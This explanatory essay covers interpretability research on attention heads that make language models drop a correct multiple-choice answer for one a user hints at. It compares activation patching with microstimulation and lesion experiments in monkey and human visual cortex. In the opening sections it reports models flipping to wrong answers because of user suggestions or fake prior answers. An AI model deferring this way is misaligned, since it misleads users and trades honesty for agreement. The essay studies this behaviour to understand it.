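Language models often switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the prompt hints at the wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied four kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions: a suggestion from the user, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example that gives the same question a wrong label. On questions where a hint had flipped the answer, they replaced head outputs at the end of the prompt with those from the prompt without the hint.

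Patching the top eight heads reversed 92% of flips in Llama 3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. (In Llama, a fifth of the test flips had also been used to select the heads.) To check whether the four kinds of hint share heads, Gupta and colleagues chose eight heads using three kinds and tested them on the fourth. In Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the heads still reversed 60–98% of the flips. The effect is spread across more heads in Qwen2.5-14B, where the top eight reversed only 44%.

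The evidence for the individual roles is weaker. Gupta and colleagues call a head a "reader" if its strongest attention from the end of the prompt falls most often on the letter of the hinted option. They call a head a "writer" if patching it reverses many flips but its strongest attention usually falls elsewhere. The reader label is based only on attention. The letter also appears in the list of options, so a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose it. On prompts with no hint, the readers' strongest attention fell on that letter in 22–47% of cases when the model chose that option, but in only 4% when it answered correctly.

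Patching most of the readers on their own has almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues tested the route from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2B, where patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only 1 when the writers were frozen. As a control, they patched three random heads from the same layers, which reversed 10 flips, or 3 with the writers frozen. The writers evidently pass on signals from many heads, so the result does not establish a circuit specific to the readers.

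#### Did training the assistant create them?

Gupta and colleagues tested whether this deference comes from post-training, the later stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant. They copied the base model's query and output weights for six of these heads into a Llama-based assistant. The share of hinted prompts on which the assistant gave the hinted answer rose only from 80% to 81–82%. To check that copying weights can change behaviour, they copied the assistant's first 12 layers into the base model, which raised its share from 21% to 90%.

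The copied heads still received their inputs from the rest of the assistant, so this result shows only that changes to those weights don't explain the behaviour. Patching the base model gives more direct evidence that the heads already had their role. In chat format, the base model rarely answers correctly, so hints can flip few correct answers. Adding eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question was enough to make it follow hints. Patching three readers and three writers, which Gupta and colleagues had identified in the finished assistant, reversed 53% of the resulting flips. Patching the writers alone reversed 48%, the readers alone 2%, and random heads 2% on average.

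Post-training still affects when and how strongly a model follows hints. Fine-tuning the base model on about 200 general assistant examples, none with hints, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as the full assistant did. In two model families, a final stage of reinforcement learning then increased the effect of hints. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the model versions from before and after that stage moved the effect of suggested answers 61–73% of the way to the other version's level.

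The circuit plays a smaller role outside multiple choice. On open-ended questions where the user states a belief, patching it reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.3–7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama 3.1-8B, it reversed 7.1%, barely more than the best random set.

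## Comparison with electrical microstimulation of the brain

Neuroscientists also need to know whether one part of a system contributes to the behaviour of the whole. In electrical microstimulation, they pass a weak current through a fine electrode in the brain and measure how the animal's behaviour changes. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, explain that recording alone isn't enough because neurons may carry information that later stages of processing don't use. Some neurons in the visual cortex, for example, respond consistently to differences between the two eyes' images that give no coherent impression of depth.

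### Moving dots and a weak current

Salzman, Newsome and colleagues stimulated the middle temporal area (MT) of rhesus monkeys, a part of the visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons are selective for the direction of motion. Each of these neurons responds most strongly to one direction, and neurons with similar preferred directions lie together in columns. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the experiments, and *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues, 1992) reports further on the method.

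A monkey watched a patch of dots for a second or two. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the others appeared at random places. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and received a drink if it was right. The researchers varied the difficulty from nearly impossible to easy by changing the percentage of dots that moved together.

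Before stimulating a site, the researchers recorded from the neurons at the electrode tip to find their preferred direction and the part of the visual field they responded to. They then showed the dots in that part of the visual field, moving in either the preferred or the opposite direction. On a random half of the trials, they stimulated the site with 10-microamp pulses, 200 per second, for as long as the dots were visible. Earlier work had found that such a current directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres of the tip, so they used sites where the preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres.

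If the monkey's judgement depends on these neurons, the current should make it choose their preferred direction more often. The current had a significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 the choices shifted towards the preferred direction. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least 29 going towards the preferred direction would be about 3 in 100 million.

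Newsome and colleagues expressed the size of the effect as the percentage of extra moving dots that would have changed the choices equally. A simple logistic model shows how this works:

log [p / (1 − p)] = a + b × dots + d × current

Here p is the probability of choosing the preferred direction, "dots" is the percentage of dots moving that way (negative for the opposite direction), and "current" is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 on the rest. The current has the same effect as raising "dots" by d / b percentage points. This equivalent increase was 7.7 points at one of the two sites that Newsome and colleagues show in detail and 20.1 at the other. If the slope b were 0.1, a value invented for illustration, a monkey that chose each direction half the time without the current would choose the preferred one 68% of the time with the current at the first site and 88% at the second.

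The current is unlikely to have biased the choices by driving the monkey's eyes towards one of the lights, because the positions of the lights varied widely between experiments and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion. The effect was also very local. In one case, stimulating two sites 250 micrometres apart biased the choices in opposite directions, matching the neurons' preferences. When the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons didn't respond to, the effect mostly or entirely disappeared.

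#### Lesions in the same area

Newsome and colleagues also destroyed small parts of MT with a toxin. The next day, one monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction on the affected side of its visual field. Its performance on the other side didn't change, nor did its ability to judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

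With daily practice, the first monkey recovered within a week. In another monkey, the researchers destroyed MT completely on one side. Its deficit shrank after the first week but was permanent, so some of the recovery depended on pathways outside MT. Newsome and colleagues also point out that they chose a display that suits MT neurons especially well, so their results don't imply that most motion perception depends on this area.

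#### What a person sees

Human patients can describe what a current makes them see, whereas a monkey in this task can only choose between two directions. *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* (Rauschecker, Dastjerdi and colleagues, 2011) describes stimulation of the human equivalent of MT in two patients who had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. The patients saw illusory motion in 24 of 26 trials. Stimulation away from this area produced no illusory motion in more than 100 trials.

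One patient saw the whole scene jump to the left, and the other saw objects vibrate in the upper right of the visual field. Rauschecker and colleagues interpret such illusions as evidence that changing activity in the area is sufficient to produce a perception of motion, whereas lesions test whether the area is necessary. The currents were at least 100 times as strong as those in the monkey experiments, so they probably affected far more neurons.

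### What patching has in common with it

Patching a head has much the same structure as the MT experiment:

| | Microstimulation in MT | Patching a head |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A cluster of neurons with similar preferred directions | One attention head |
| Intervention | A weak current while the dots are visible | Activity recorded on another prompt |
| Comparison | Similar trials without the current | The same prompt without the patch |
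| Outcome | Change in the odds of choosing one direction | Change in the logit difference |
| Scale | Number of extra dots with the same effect | Share of the effect of changing the prompt |

Microstimulation and patching have closely similar outcome measures. The coefficient d in the logistic model and the change in logit difference are both changes in the log odds of one option against another, where the options are directions for microstimulation and tokens for patching. Both methods express the effect of an internal change in terms of a change to the input. Neither captures effects outside the two options, such as the whole scene jumping to the left.

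In the MT experiments, the researchers first measured the neurons' preferred direction and used it to predict which way the monkeys' choices would shift. Patching studies often patch every head first and then look for a function that fits the ones with large effects. To follow the MT design, a researcher would first determine from a head's attention or weights which token it should favour, and then test whether patching the head shifts the output towards that token. A head whose effect happens to be large would often fail this test.

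#### Who makes the comparison?

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) discusses lesions, magnetic stimulation through the skull and control of neurons with light alongside ablation and patching in artificial networks, but its comparison doesn't include electrical microstimulation.

*Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) uses the term "microstimulation" for changes to recorded brain data that a language model then describes in words. For example, increasing activity associated with people made the model more likely to mention people in scenes that contained none. The intervention changes the model's input rather than one of its attention heads.

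*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes trying neuroscience's methods on artificial networks, because a researcher can observe and change every unit. Jonas and Kording had earlier tried these methods on a simulated microprocessor. Lindsay considers a neural network more suitable because, like the brain, it consists of many simple units that combine weighted inputs in parallel. *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, by Lindsay and Bau, argues similarly.

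### How a current differs from a patch

A current makes neurons fire in a pattern that natural vision may never produce. Cicmil and Krug note that the current is thought to activate axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, so it can affect cells whose bodies lie some distance away. The activity can then spread to other neurons. Newsome and colleagues couldn't tell exactly which neurons they had stimulated, because they had measured preferred directions only along the electrode's path.

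A patch changes only the selected component, and the activity it inserts is natural, though the resulting combination of activations may be off-distribution. The equivalent in a brain would be to replace a region's response to one stimulus with its response to another, which He et al. describe as often technically infeasible.

Other network interventions are closer to a current. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) distinguishes swapping in activity from another input from ablation and from steering, which usually means adding a vector to the model's activity. It proposes using "activation patching" only for the swap, although many researchers use the term more broadly. The nearest counterparts are roughly these:

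| In the brain | In a network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weak current in one column | Adding a vector | The researcher chooses the vector, while the current's effect depends on which neurons lie nearby |
| Current strong enough to disrupt the task | Adding random noise | The current also spreads to neighbouring tissue |
| Lesion | Ablation or deleting weights | The brain can reorganise afterwards |
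| Often infeasible | Patching | — |

Researchers must choose the strength of an added vector, as they do with a current. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) builds steering vectors from transcripts of human speech by subtracting the model's average activity on a comparison group from its average on a target group. It tests eight strengths at each of eight layers and uses the weakest that gives the intended kind of answer. In MT, a stronger current isn't always more effective. Cicmil and Krug report that increasing it from 10 to 80 microamps removed the bias towards the preferred direction and made the monkeys worse at the task. They suggest that the stronger current added noise to the area and may have spread beyond the chosen site.

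An electrical current carries no information about direction, so it can bias a monkey towards a particular direction only because neurons with similar preferences lie next to each other. Attention heads have no such arrangement, since renumbering the heads within a layer, together with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. Head 9.10 is therefore no closer to 9.9 in any meaningful sense than 9.2 is, and stimulating two sites 250 micrometres apart has no counterpart in a transformer. A patch also cannot accidentally spread to the next head, unless several heads share the same keys and values.

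Deleting weights is the closest counterpart to a lesion. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) sets a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a component's weights to zero in models with about a billion parameters. It leaves the remaining weights unchanged, because enlarging them to make up for the loss, as dropout usually does, would strengthen the surviving connections. The component then stays damaged on every input, whereas a researcher can remove a patch before the next run.

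Repeated stimulation can also change the brain, whereas patching has no after-effects on the model. In a study that Cicmil and Krug review, monkeys learned to detect currents of 6–10 microamps in the primary visual cortex, but became worse at seeing faint images in the corresponding part of the visual field. Retraining them on the images restored their vision and made them less sensitive to the current.

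### A feature that the task doesn't require

Electrically stimulating a site that is strongly tuned to the direction of motion can still have no effect on a monkey's choices. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) investigated a possible reason in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*. Most MT neurons also respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that helps an animal judge depth. The monkeys had to judge direction, so disparity was irrelevant to the right answer.

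DeAngelis and Newsome stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys, all with strong direction tuning. They set the disparity of the dots to a value at which the neurons at each site responded strongly. The current had the same effect as 38.7% more dots moving together at one site with weak disparity tuning, but no significant effect at another with strong disparity tuning.

| Monkey | Sites | Correlation between disparity tuning and the current's effect |
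|---|---|---|
| S | 38 | −0.69 |
| T | 36 | −0.52 |
| R | 28 | −0.03 |

In monkeys S and T, stimulation worked mainly at sites with weak disparity tuning. Separate recordings at 571 sites showed no significant relationship between disparity tuning and direction tuning, which is evidence against the explanation that neurons with strong disparity tuning carry poorer information about direction. DeAngelis and Newsome instead suggest that the monkeys used different strategies. Monkey R may have drawn on more of the available neurons, and it could judge direction with fewer dots moving together than the other two could.

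Monkey T later did a depth task, and the pattern reversed. Stimulation had large effects at sites with strong disparity tuning and little or no effect at sites with weak tuning. This makes it unlikely that stimulation at certain sites failed regardless of the task. He and colleagues describe the same reasoning for lesions, where it is called a double dissociation. If damage to one part impairs only one ability and damage to another part impairs only a different ability, the two abilities probably depend on different parts.

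#### The matching problem in a network

A head can likewise carry the relevant information but have little effect because of some other property of its output. For example, a function vector from multiple-choice questions may fail on open-ended ones, and a researcher who tests only open-ended questions could wrongly conclude that information about the concept is missing. DeAngelis and Newsome similarly suggest that earlier MT experiments may have found no effect at many sites because nobody had measured the sites' disparity tuning.

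Cicmil and Krug describe an even closer parallel to information that a probe can decode but the model doesn't use. Some MT neurons respond precisely enough to account for a monkey's judgements of very small differences in depth, but stimulating MT changed only judgements of larger differences. Similarly, Lindsay reports that highly selective units in artificial networks can matter less for performance than their selectivity suggests.

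In a network, a researcher can use path patching to find which later components use a head's output. DeAngelis and Newsome had to infer the equivalent in monkeys from behaviour. The difference between their monkeys corresponds to differences between separately trained models, not between copies of one model, which have the same weights and use a given head in the same way on the same prompt.

### Brief interventions and permanent lesions

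A brief intervention can make a brain region seem more important than it is. Williams's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* describes a study of rats and songbirds in which temporarily disturbing a brain region disrupted behaviour that survived permanent lesions of the same region. The study suggests that sudden changes can disturb other regions that the behaviour requires.

Suppose region B controls a movement and normally receives steady input from region A, although it doesn't need any information from A. Suddenly silencing A could stop B from working properly, so A would appear to control the movement. After a permanent lesion, B might adjust to the missing input and the movement could return. This would explain the rat and songbird results, and the brief experiment would still correctly show that silencing A disrupts the movement, even though A doesn't control it.

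Zero ablation carries the same risk, because later heads may rely on the constant part of a head's output. Mean ablation and patching from a matched prompt largely preserve that part. A neuroscientist who silences a brain region has no equally precise way to preserve the constant part of its output.

The difference between brief and permanent interventions in an animal's brain has no counterpart in a network with fixed weights. On any given prompt, zeroing a head's output for one run has the same effect as permanently deleting the weights that produce that output. Backup heads may compensate within the same run, but they don't improve with practice. Even a permanent "lesion" in a network is therefore closer in this respect to a brief intervention in an animal.

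To imitate recovery from a lesion, a researcher would have to train the damaged model further. If performance returned, the retrained model wouldn't need the head, but the original model might still have used it. Similarly, the monkey that recovered from a small MT lesion within a week may have used the damaged tissue before the lesion.

### Predicting the effect in advance

Preferred directions make the effects of stimulation simple to predict in MT, but the effects are harder to predict in areas that respond to whole objects. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) tried to predict them with an artificial neural network in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*. They worked with two macaques that had grids of electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Their long-term aim is a visual prosthesis that lets blind people perceive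 objects instead of spots of light.

In most artificial networks, a unit's location has no meaning. Mehrer and colleagues therefore used networks whose units lie on a two-dimensional sheet and trained them so that neighbouring units respond similarly. They matched positions on this sheet to the monkeys' electrodes by comparing responses to the same images. They then simulated a current by increasing the activity of nearby units, with an effect that decreased with distance d from the electrode:

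effect at distance d = effect at the electrode × exp(−d / λ)

The constant λ, which increases with the strength of the current, sets how far the effect spreads. For each candidate site, the researchers generated seven images that gradually changed in the way the site was most sensitive to. The monkey saw one image and chose which of two others it resembled. The researchers used the network to predict how far stimulation would shift these choices, then tested the sites and images with the largest predicted effects.

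| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | Two | One |
| Correlation between predicted and observed shifts | 0.58 and 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Average shift in the intended direction | Not significant | Significant (p = 0.043) |

In the first experiment, the network predicted fairly well which combinations of site and images would have larger effects, but stimulation didn't reliably shift the choices in the intended direction overall. In the second, which allowed more candidate sites, the choices shifted as intended, but the network's predictions no longer matched where the effect was larger. The researchers couldn't repeat this experiment in the other monkey because signal quality had declined.

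The results are encouraging for an early test, but neither experiment showed both that stimulation worked as intended and that the network could predict the size of its effect. Mehrer and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare their choices with randomly selected sites and images. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the network's guidance contributed to the shift in the second experiment.

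This problem is easier for attribution patching, because its gradients come from the same model that the researcher will patch. Mehrer and colleagues had to use an artificial network as a substitute for each macaque's brain, so their errors could come from the substitute, the match between its units and the electrodes, or the simulation of the current. A closer counterpart to their study would use heads in one language model to predict the effects of patching heads in another.
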